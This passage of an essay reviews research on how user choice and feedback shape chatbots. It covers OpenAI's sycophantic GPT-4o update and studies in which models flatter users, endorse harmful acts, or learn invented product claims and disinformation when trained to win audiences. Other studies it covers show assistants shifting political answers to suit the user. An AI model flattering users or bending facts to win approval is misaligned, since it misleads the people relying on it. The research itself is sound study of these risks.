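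It also matters whether people who leave stay in touch with those who remain. Swedish emigrants wrote home and sent tickets, so employers had to take seriously the possibility that more workers would follow. A Nigerian peanut shipper who switched from rail to lorries had no particular reason to help the remaining customers get a better railway.

It also matters how much the organisation loses when people leave. It can lose money, but also labour or reputation, as in Ljusne. The airlines had something to lose with each unhappy passenger, while the subsidised railway had very little. Even a few departures can matter if the customers are large. If five of the 100 chatbot subscribers were businesses that provided half of the company's revenue, the company would probably respond quickly to their complaints.

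Finally, the people who stay need some way to turn a complaint into a decision. *Effective Voice (2020)* distinguishes speech that has a binding effect from the much more common kind that only expresses a feeling. Swedish workers had unions that could call a strike, and Mexican villagers had a legal procedure for claiming land. Without such means, closing the exit may leave people stuck and silent, and it would be cruel to trap them in the hope that they will organise.

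### Fixing the answer and staying a customer

A personalised chatbot does badly on most of these conditions. Once our user has told her chatbot to reason from animal welfare, she stops pressing thumbs-down. If five of the ten critics do the same, the company receives five complaints instead of ten and loses no revenue, whereas the Nigerian railway lost freight when its customers left.

She also can't threaten to leave very convincingly, because she is now content with the product. Nobody else sees her private exit, so it doesn't show other users that they share a grievance. The people who can write a good instruction are likely to be the ones who could have clearly explained the default's faults. Users who are worse at prompting, or who never open the settings, keep the old answers and lose an ally.

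This is an inference from studies of railways, villages and airlines, and none of them tested it on chatbot users. Two earlier episodes fit it loosely, though both have other good explanations. OpenAI had added controls for warmth by the time GPT-4o's admirers lost their second protest, and members of the Community Models trials often stopped using the chatbots whose rules they had written together.

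The damage could be small, because many people who change a setting would never have complained. If only one of the five who fixed their own chatbot had been a potential critic, nine would remain and they would still win.

Custom instructions can also give a company some of the information it would otherwise get from complaints. If 5% of subscribers tell a chatbot to stop hedging on moral questions, the company can see that in their instructions, provided its privacy rules allow it to read them.

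Some complaints remain after a private fix, such as our user's objection to what the chatbot tells other people about animals. Hirschman similarly noticed that parents who move their children to a private school still have a reason to care about state schools, because they have to live in a society full of people educated there. We should therefore expect personalisation to reduce complaints about emoji and long-winded answers more than complaints about the model's morals. Even so, it is easier to campaign about something that annoys you every day than about something you now only imagine other people reading.

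A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving a random half of its users a new setting for how readily the chatbot takes sides on moral questions, then counting complaints about the default from each half. If complaints fell only among people who used the setting, they would have solved their own problem. If complaints also fell among people who knew about the setting but left it alone, that would look more like Sellars's second channel, in which people stop expecting anyone to join them.

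The company could also put a button next to the custom instructions that lets users propose theirs as the default for everyone. Users would get the answers they wanted, and the company would still learn what they disliked about the default.

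## What users choose when they can: accuracy, agreement or party

A company can learn from custom instructions what its users want, but that isn't always what serves them well. The case for exit is strongest when it is. In experiments, people rate advice more highly when it supports their side in a quarrel, but they also say they prefer neutral answers about politics. When Americans chose among four AI systems, party had a moderate effect on their choices, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy.

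### An update that test users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

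Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably part of the cause. OpenAI combines several reward signals to score a model's answers in training, and the update added one based on these ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a fraction *w* of the total score, the flattering answer wins when

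0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 1.0(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which happens once *w* passes 3/7, or about 43%. A company could raise the weight from 20% to 40% and the honest answer would still win, but at 45% it would lose.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have resolved the disagreement, so it relied on the users' response and released the update. It later said this decision was wrong.

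The wider public was less pleased, as Hall recounts in Free Systems. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first but tire of it, or perhaps the critics were reacting to other people's conversations. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities, since no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But if one of those personalities is more flattering than the rest, people who like flattery can switch to it.

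This weakness isn't unique to exit, though, because ratings are a form of voice. If users misjudge an answer, a company that relies on their ratings will make much the same mistake as one that relies on its subscriber numbers.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models were 49% more likely than people to endorse something a user had done or was thinking of doing. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts about disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

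The models also responded to statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. When they clearly endorsed or rejected the act, they endorsed it 47% of the time. For the typical model, only about 1,400 of the 6,560 replies seem to have been that clear, so it clearly endorsed the act in roughly a tenth of all replies. These rates may not describe current chatbots, since the models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. People's reactions to flattery have probably changed less.

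To study those reactions, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. At random, people got either a chatbot that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales:

| | Effect of the agreeable chatbot, in points |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
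| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.61 |

The agreeable chatbot changed how people saw the quarrel more than it raised their opinion of the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute. Of the participants who had received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable advice.

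Many participants didn't see a trade-off between agreement and accuracy, so their choices may not show that they preferred agreement. They often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They apparently wanted a fair judge and thought this chatbot was one. Collina and colleagues' theorems assume that Alice knows how each model behaves, but these participants didn't know how the chatbots behaved.

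Each person in the experiment used only one of the two chatbots, so nobody chose between them. Someone who saw both sets of answers might notice that one chatbot always took her side, and trust it less. The other chatbot criticized what people had done, so some may have liked the agreeable one simply because it didn't criticize them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. People also said whether they would return to the chatbot after only one conversation, which doesn't show whether they would keep using it for a year.

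### Models that compete for an audience

If people reward the wrong qualities, competition could make models worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The training worked as follows:

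1. A model wrote two versions of a message from the same facts.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, read both versions, gave their thoughts and picked one.
3. The model trained on the version that most of them preferred. In one variant, it also learned to predict their thoughts.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version. These are the results for the variant that learned from the audience's thoughts:

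| Task and model | Share of contests won | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
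| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The problem grew in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Llama's social media posts were the exception, becoming more accurate as they became more popular.

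The paper's best-known figures are relative increases, which look much larger than the changes in percentage points. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, but only from under 2% of posts to under 5%. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen, whose gain in votes under the same training was only 2.4 points.

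In sales, Llama won about six more contests in every hundred, while misleading pitches rose by only about three in every thousand, so deception can't explain most of its extra wins. The training seems to have made the pitches more appealing in general, with slightly more invented claims as a side effect. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou didn't run this check for elections or social media.

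The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't tell that the silicone was made up. A chatbot's user often finds out when its advice is wrong. If she buys a case on its advice and the case turns out to be hard plastic, she has a reason to trust the chatbot less, so competition for regular users should discourage factual mistakes more than competition for a single click. But if she asks it whether she was to blame for a quarrel, she may never find out whether its answer was right.

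### What partisans say they want

On politics, people's stated preferences are more encouraging. In research by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, supporters of both parties and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture* how the team showed Americans chatbots' answers to contentious questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Respondents rated the quality of the answers and judged whether they were slanted, and in which direction.

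The study included about 10,000 respondents and 24 models. When the team instructed models to be more neutral, people noticed less slant and, on average, expressed more interest in using the model again.

Some of this could be circular, since people may call an answer neutral and rate it highly because they agree with it. That can't be the whole explanation, because even Democrats thought three of the five major models leaned left. People may also find it easier to be fair-minded about politics than about their own behaviour. An answer that gives both sides of the death penalty debate doesn't criticise them personally, as a critical answer about their own quarrels would.

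For several reasons, people might approve of neutral answers in a survey and still return to a chatbot that shares their views. The survey respondents were judging answers to questions that someone else had written without a slant. At home, people choose their own questions, and the wording may reveal what they hope to hear. The chatbot may also know a lot about them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models adjust their political answers to the person who seems to be asking. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore both praise neutrality, get different answers from the same chatbot, and each believe theirs was neutral.

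Hall suggests in Free Systems that users may be torn between wanting neutral answers, on reflection, and enjoying being told what they want to hear. He cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though they ended up less informed.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a theoretical model of an AI with two goals, to be accurate and to please the person it advises. In this model, users who don't know about the second goal mistake political accommodation for information. Knowing about it lets users correct for the predictable slant, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser.

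To see why, suppose a policy has an even chance of working and a chatbot is talking to one of its supporters. The chatbot always tells her the policy works when it does, and also tells her so 80% of the time when it doesn't. If she takes the chatbot at its word, she becomes convinced that the policy works. If she knows how often it gives this answer in each case, she can calculate that the policy's chance of working is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, which is barely higher than the 50% she started with. Her scepticism keeps her from being fooled, but it can't recover the information the chatbot left out.

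### Choosing a model by party

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and colleagues directly studied how people choose among models. In the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose a system when accurate answers earned them money. The researchers randomly showed participants either the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and varied whether they began with political or general knowledge questions.

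Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one.

A gap of 19.9 points still leaves a lot of overlap between the parties' choices. With only two models, one favoured by each party, this gap would mean that about 60% of people chose their own side's model and 40% chose the other side's. The first gap would mean about 55% and 45%.

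Payment didn't shrink the gap, possibly because party affected people's beliefs about which model was accurate. People who pick a model just to show their loyalties should stop when it could cost them money. But a Republican who sincerely believes that Grok is more accurate will pick it with or without payment, and a Democrat who believes the same of Claude will pick Claude. Neither is knowingly giving up accuracy for politics. The larger gap in the second task doesn't mean that payment made people more partisan, since by then they had also seen more of the systems' answers.

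About 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among four. Törnberg and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 65% even with neutral labels and 77% with brand names, so the names made people more consistent. They warn against treating this as mere habit, since someone may return to a model because she still thinks it's the best.

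Grok's appeal to Republicans is surprising given Hall's research. When he and his colleagues surveyed Americans about models available in summer 2025, Grok came out as the most left-leaning major model. Its answers may have changed since, or the reputation of its owner, Elon Musk, may influence Republicans more than the answers do. His reputation could only have affected participants who saw the brand names, though.

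Chatbots might also help people get past party loyalties. People tend to avoid information from members of an opposing group, even when group membership is irrelevant to the question. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, whose first study surveyed 1,054 American adults, presents evidence that AI can get around this tendency. A Republican who would never ask a Democrat about tax policy may be willing to ask a chatbot. This advantage presumably depends on people not associating the chatbot with the opposing party, and it could shrink if each brand acquires a political reputation.

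### Which chatbots Americans use

Outside the laboratory, most people use products without a strong association with either party. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of adults who ever used each of seven chatbots in February 2026:

| | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | 19% |
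| Gemini | 24% | 30% | 11% |
| Copilot | 17% | 17% | 10% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| Grok | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 7% | 1% |

At most 14% of adults used Grok or Claude, the two systems that divided the parties in the experiment. Claude's share has probably grown since the survey ended on 23 February, because the surge in people deleting ChatGPT came five days later.

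Pew Research Center splits these figures by age but not by party. *The Politics of AI* compares how often Democrats and Republicans use AI, but not which products they use. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were frequent users. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, and it reversed after also adjusting for occupation and industry. Democrats seem to use AI more because of their education and the jobs they do.

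Most people also choose a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with politics. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same Pew survey in full, reports that about four in ten adults used chatbots to look for information and 38% of employed adults used them for work. Only 13% of adults got news from them. If someone picks Copilot because it comes with her employer's software, we learn nothing about her values from that choice.

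People also use more than one chatbot. About half of adults use chatbots, and the shares in the table add up to 116%, so the average user has tried more than two of the seven. The shares include occasional use, and some people probably came across Meta AI inside an app they already had. Still, someone who uses Grok for politics and ChatGPT for everything else is less isolated than an experiment with a choice of four systems might suggest.

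Party could become more important. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties had barely differed. If people come to see AI companies as friendly or hostile to their party, they may choose chatbots accordingly, regardless of the answers the chatbots give.

### How far choices reveal considered values

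Users' choices reveal more about their values when they can see what they are choosing. A user who leaves a chatbot because it keeps getting her spreadsheets wrong has good evidence that it is inaccurate. She has less to go on if she prefers the chatbot that took her side against her sister, because she knows only that she found it convincing.

Users' ratings can even conflict with their own values. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research on conversations that could push users towards false beliefs or towards actions that go against their values. Users rated these conversations above those with an ordinary helpful assistant.

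Not every preference for agreement should be treated this way. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort and know that she wants it. The user who told her chatbot to reason from animal welfare also gets answers she agrees with, but she asked for that perspective and can take it into account when she reads them. Hall's menu of political perspectives relies on the same kind of open choice. Still, in a Stanford GSB article he wonders whether it's good if an AI chosen for its values "only tells you things you already believe".

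A standing instruction may therefore be better evidence of considered values than a thumbs-up. A user can think it over and instruct her chatbot to tell her when she is in the wrong, then press thumbs-down when it does. A company that trains on that rating gives her the opposite of what she asked for. The company could instead point out the conflict and ask her which she meant.

Researchers could test this by giving people two unnamed assistants for a month, one more agreeable and the other more candid. They would then show participants how both had answered the same personal and political questions and ask which they wanted to keep. If people had mostly used the agreeable assistant but chose to keep the candid one, a company relying on usage figures would have misjudged what they wanted.

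## Do divided audiences pull models apart?

A model trained on its users' ratings learns from whoever uses it. If Democrats and Republicans gather at different companies, each company's model may drift towards its users' politics, and that difference may lead more people to choose the model closer to their own views. In the laboratory, partisan feedback makes identical copies of a model diverge, but the effect nearly disappears when the training is gentler or the copies learn from a shared audience. Nobody has shown this divergence in a commercial chatbot. A single assistant can already give people on opposite political sides different answers, however.

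### A loop with three links

Törnberg and colleagues, who drew on the experiment about choosing models by party, call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral". Differences other than party can also start it. Suppose one company's model is slightly more willing to give a verdict on eating meat, and people who want a verdict switch to it. They press thumbs-up when it takes a side, the company trains on the ratings, and the next version takes sides more readily. People who prefer balance then leave for a rival, whose model gets even less praise for giving verdicts.

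The loop works only if three conditions hold:

- Users' politics affect which model they choose.
- Feedback from different audiences makes models differ in a lasting way, including on questions nobody rated.
- Users notice those differences and choose accordingly.

The model-choice experiment supports the first condition, and Törnberg and colleagues tested the second by retraining models. They haven't tested the third directly. People in the choice experiment picked among existing products, and nobody has yet asked users to choose between two unlabelled copies of a model that differ only in whose feedback trained them.

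Earlier mathematical work suggests that such a loop can be good for users. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies users who drift towards the services that suit them and services that retrain on the users they attract. In every stable outcome, each group uses a single service. Under mild assumptions, the arrangement that serves users best overall is one of these stable outcomes.

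Suppose half of all users want the answer 0, half want 1, and each user's loss is the square of the error. A single shared model would answer 0.5, giving everyone a loss of 0.25. If each half had its own model, every user's loss would be zero. But each model would be off by 1 for the other half, so its average loss across all users would be 0.5, twice that of the shared model.

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, prove that this second number can become arbitrarily bad, even when one model could have served everybody well. A company gets no data from the people its model has put off, so it can't learn how to win them back. Their remedy is to let each model also learn from its rivals' answers, which works if a company knows which rival is good or if most of them are. AI developers often train on other models' outputs, which might also limit political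 differences between models. But Narang and colleagues tested the remedy on tasks like predicting film ratings, and a rival's answer about abortion isn't evidence of a correct answer in the way its prediction of a film rating is.

### Training copies on partisan feedback

Törnberg and colleagues used three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They made two copies of each and trained them as follows:

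1. The original model wrote eight answers to each of 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. Each answer had to pick one of the survey's options.
2. For each question, the researchers drew 50 synthetic users. For one copy 90% of them were Democrats, and for the other 90% were Republicans.
3. Each synthetic user preferred the answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular.
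4. Each copy trained on its own audience's preferences.

The copies then answered 160 new questions that also divided the parties. The researchers repeated the whole process five times for each model.

| Model | Questions on which the copies differed | Roughly, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 19 |

Some of these differences come from chance in training, not politics. The study did not train pairs of copies on the same mix of users, which would have shown how much copies differ by chance. The direction of the differences is better evidence. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats relative to Republicans. For any one model, the probability of all five runs going in this direction by chance is 1 in 32.

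The political shift was smaller than the table might suggest. One can score an answer by subtracting its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. In the runs used to set up the simulation, the stronger training separated the copies' average scores by only about 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points. Many of the changed answers must have barely affected this gap, or narrowed it.

The feedback was also more partisan than real people's would be, and the 90/10 split was only part of the reason. The study had every synthetic user prefer their party's most common answer. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes to a yes-or-no question. Under this rule, every Democrat prefers yes and every Republican prefers no, so 90% of the first audience and 10% of the second prefer yes. If synthetic users had varied as real ones do, the figures would have been 67% and 43%. When both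 parties have the same most common answer, the rule can instead hide a real difference between them. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in the market.

Gentler training almost removed the effect. With one pass through the data instead of two, and a third of the learning rate, the copies of Qwen differed on 5 of 160 questions (3.1%) and the copies of Mistral on 6 (3.8%).

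### Subjects the feedback left out

A model might learn only that its users like certain answers about taxes, or it might infer that they are Republicans and change its answers about immigration too. To find out which, Törnberg and colleagues removed one broad subject at a time from the training questions and tested the copies only on that subject. The four subjects were foreign policy, government and media, economic policy and welfare, and culture and immigration.

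With the first wording of the instructions, Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8% of questions about the missing subject and kept about two-thirds of their political gap. With the second wording, they differed on 33.7% and kept over four-fifths of the gap. Mistral's answers shifted reliably in the expected direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies gave different answers, but which copy leaned towards the Democrats depended on the subject and the wording.

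Qwen's average gives each subject equal weight, so the eight usable questions on foreign policy count as much as the 47 or 48 on culture and immigration. Even so, the result makes the loop more plausible. Users rate answers to only a tiny share of the questions a model can be asked, so their feedback can change its politics in general only if it also affects other subjects.

### Pooling the feedback

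If separate audiences drive the models apart, a shared audience should keep them together. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on a still smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population. If that population is evenly divided between the parties, each step corresponds to a less lopsided audience:

| Feedback from the shared pool | Equivalent audience | Questions on which the copies differed |
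|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90/10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50/50 | 3.8% |

By the last row, the two copies were learning from the same population, so the difference between them gives some idea of how much two copies differ by chance. That difference is about the same as the one after gentler training, though the gentler training used other models.

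The 60/40 row is probably the most realistic, since it roughly matches the larger party gap in the model-choice experiment. At that level, the copies still differed on one question in ten.

The researchers ran each condition once, so the individual steps are uncertain. A companion test varied the number of synthetic users who rated each question, and the copies differed on 20.6% of questions with 10 users, 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The pooling test also used 20 users per question, so its first row should match the 26.9%, but it was five points higher, at 31.9%. Chance could therefore account for a single step in either test, but it is much less likely to explain the pooling test's fall from 31.9% to 3.8%.

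### From a choice gap to a simulation

No experiment has followed users and models through many rounds of choosing and retraining, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated them. Their simulation has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Half of the users cluster around −0.4 and half around +0.4. The models start close to the centre. In each of 100 rounds, users tend to choose models near their own position, and each model then moves:

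new position = old position + η × (audience's average − old position) − λ × old position

Here η (eta) is how strongly a model responds to its audience, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the company pulls the model back to the centre.

The simulation also needs a number for how much users care about political fit, which the researchers call α (alpha). They worked it out from the choice experiment. Imagine two models at −0.10 and +0.10, each a distance *d* = 0.10 from the centre. A right-leaning user is 0.20 closer to the second model than to the first, and chooses it with probability

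1 / (1 + e^(−2α*d*))

If left-leaning users behave the same way in reverse, the gap *g* between the groups' choices is twice this probability minus 1, which equals tanh(α*d*). Turning the formula round gives

α = atanh(*g*) / *d*

The first task in the experiment produced a gap of 10.3 percentage points. If the distance *d* that users perceived between the models was 0.10, then α = atanh(0.103)/0.10, or about 1.03. But nobody measured *d*. If it was only 0.05, the same gap implies that users are twice as sensitive, with α at about 2.07.

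### When differences grow and when they fade

Under the update rule, a model moves further from the centre only if its audience's average position is more than (1 + λ/η) times its own. In the main simulation, where η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the audience must be more than 1.2 times as far out as the model.

With two models and users at −0.4 and +0.4, the average position of a model's audience is 0.4 × *g* from the centre. This simplified market gives a rough idea of what the experiment's two choice gaps would lead to:

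| Gap in choices | Models' distance from centre | α | Audience's average | Average needed for growth | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 | fade |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | fade |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | fade |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | grow |

In the first three rows, the users are so mixed that the models drift back towards the centre. In the last row, a fairly small difference between the models attracts audiences more partisan than the models are, and the models move away from the centre towards those audiences.

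The main simulation uses α = 4, close to that last row, and its models move apart. They start with slight left-right differences and generally keep that order, with a correlation of 0.974 between their first and last positions. Shuffling the feedback so that each model learned from randomly chosen users largely removed the differences. Giving every model the same pooled feedback also suppressed them. The models separated more when users tended to return to the same model.

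A company can also prevent the separation by pulling harder towards the centre. If λ rises to 0.05, the audience has to be twice as far out as the model for the separation to grow, and it shrinks even in the last row of the table. The retraining experiments give a range for η, from about 0.017 with gentle training to 0.070 with strong training, but no value for λ. With gentle training and λ at 0.01, the average needed in the last row rises to almost exactly 0.08, so the separation in that market would barely grow.

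Even when differences between models grow, they have a limit. A simulated model settles where the pull of its audience and the pull of the centre cancel out. With the main settings, that is five-sixths of the way from the centre to its audience's average position. In the simulation, a model never becomes more partisan than its typical user. The simulation keeps users' views fixed and has them choose models only by political fit and habit, while real users also care about price and how well a model handles practical tasks.

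### One assistant, different answers

A company could avoid losing either side by training one model to recognise who is asking. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with a balanced mix of partisan feedback, labelling each synthetic user as a Democrat or a Republican. After training, Mistral gave a different answer on about 19 to 24% of new questions when told the user's party. Qwen did so on only 3 to 4%, and GPT-OSS's results depended on the wording.

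The researchers trained each model only once, so the ranking may not replicate. The Mistral result still shows a weakness in pooling as a remedy. Although the feedback was perfectly balanced, the model gave the two sides different answers because it could see each user's party. Neither side would have had a political reason to leave for a rival, so they would have stayed divided while using the same product.

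Models adapt like this without any special training. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six leading models survey questions that divide the parties, changing only a short introduction. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of the questions. This share fell to between 14 and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

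The models shifted eight times as far to the right as to the left on the researchers' main measure, partly because they had less room to move left. They may also have treated users as left-leaning by default. When asked what an unidentified user wanted to hear, they picked the answer favoured by Democrats 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a self-described progressive.

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot by party, though. In Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted users revealed their views on a topic over several turns of small talk, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. The audit covered six assistants and 7,500 conversations, and only the user's stated politics varied within each topic. On whether abortion should be legal, the assistants behaved very differently. The scores run from 0 (illegal in all cases) to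 10 (legal in all cases):

| Assistant | Replies that took no position | Average score when it did, from the lowest-scoring group of users to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate throughout |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

GPT-5.5 answered almost all users and leaned towards their beliefs. Claude usually took no position, but it took one in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in only about 3% of its replies to everyone else. Most of the other ranges are based on few answers because the assistants refused so often.

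The assistants were firmer where the evidence or a moral consensus is strong. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four assistants gave sceptics and believers nearly the same answer. Gemma took a position in only about half of its replies to sceptics. Grok's score for agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.64 out of 10 when it knew nothing about the user to 6.78 with strong sceptics. All six readily adapted to users' opinions of pineapple on pizza, so they showed restraint on other topics despite being able to adapt.

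Timoneda queried the commercial models through their developers' APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, including their own, but the main results held with either model's scores alone.

How a model learns about its user also matters. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models and found that some responded more to a user's label, such as "Faith and Flag Conservative", and others more to a user's opinion. Giving both generally moved the answer by less than the sum of their separate effects. Assigning the model its own political character changed its starting position but had little effect on how far it moved towards the user. A company that gives its model a fixed outlook therefore shouldn't expect everyone to get the same answers.

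### What an assistant remembers

An assistant with a memory can carry information about a user's politics into later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used either custom instructions or memory to give ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, four opinions typical of a Republican or a Democrat, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines. They then asked it eight questions about other topics in new chats.

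When asked for three ways to improve the world, the version with Republican instructions suggested church programmes and secure borders, while the Democratic version suggested universal education and action on climate change. The two versions gave much the same answers about the effects of climate change and listed much the same recent scientific developments.

This is a small study. Its measure of shared vocabulary doesn't separate the parties well, since the two Republican versions (memory and instructions) had no more words in common with each other than with their Democratic counterparts. The evidence that the parties' versions differ comes from what the answers recommended, and the researchers mostly collected one answer to each question for each version. They also had trouble getting ChatGPT to store the opinions in memory. Repeating a statement ten times didn't work, and after 20 messages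 against diversity programmes they had to tell it outright to remember the view.

Real conversations may reveal less about a person's politics than these scripts do. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers had two models explain political topics with and without those chats. The chats moved the explanations towards a student's views only where the model had inferred those views correctly, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. Someone who uses a chatbot only for coursework may never reveal enough for it to infer their politics.

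### What companies do with feedback

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six commercial chatbot developers and found that all six train on users' chats, though some let users opt out. The policies don't show how much those chats affect a model's political answers.

Meta has published the most detailed account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart, then rewarded the chatbot for such replies. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them. Its weights were 0.3 for hearts, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, so hearts made up about 23% of the total weight. The chatbot became bubblier, and some versions learned to end with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

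So user reactions can change a live product, as they probably did when GPT-4o became too flattering. But Meta's users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The paper didn't measure whether the chatbot's politics changed. If people seldom react to political answers, the reactions may contain little information about politics, although Qwen's results suggest that preferences on one subject can spread to others.

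Other parts of commercial training limit how far a model shifts, much as λ does in the simulation. OpenAI first trains on examples of ideal answers, then scores new answers for correctness, safety and fit with its Model Spec as well as for whether users like them. The laboratory copies had no such competing goals, only a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They were also far smaller than commercial models and learned from multiple-choice answers, which are a poor stand-in for a long conversation about immigration.

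A company could measure this risk by training two copies of its model on its real user ratings, giving more weight to conservative users in one and to liberal users in the other. If the copies gave similar political answers, its ordinary safeguards would be working. If they didn't, it could balance the ratings before training.

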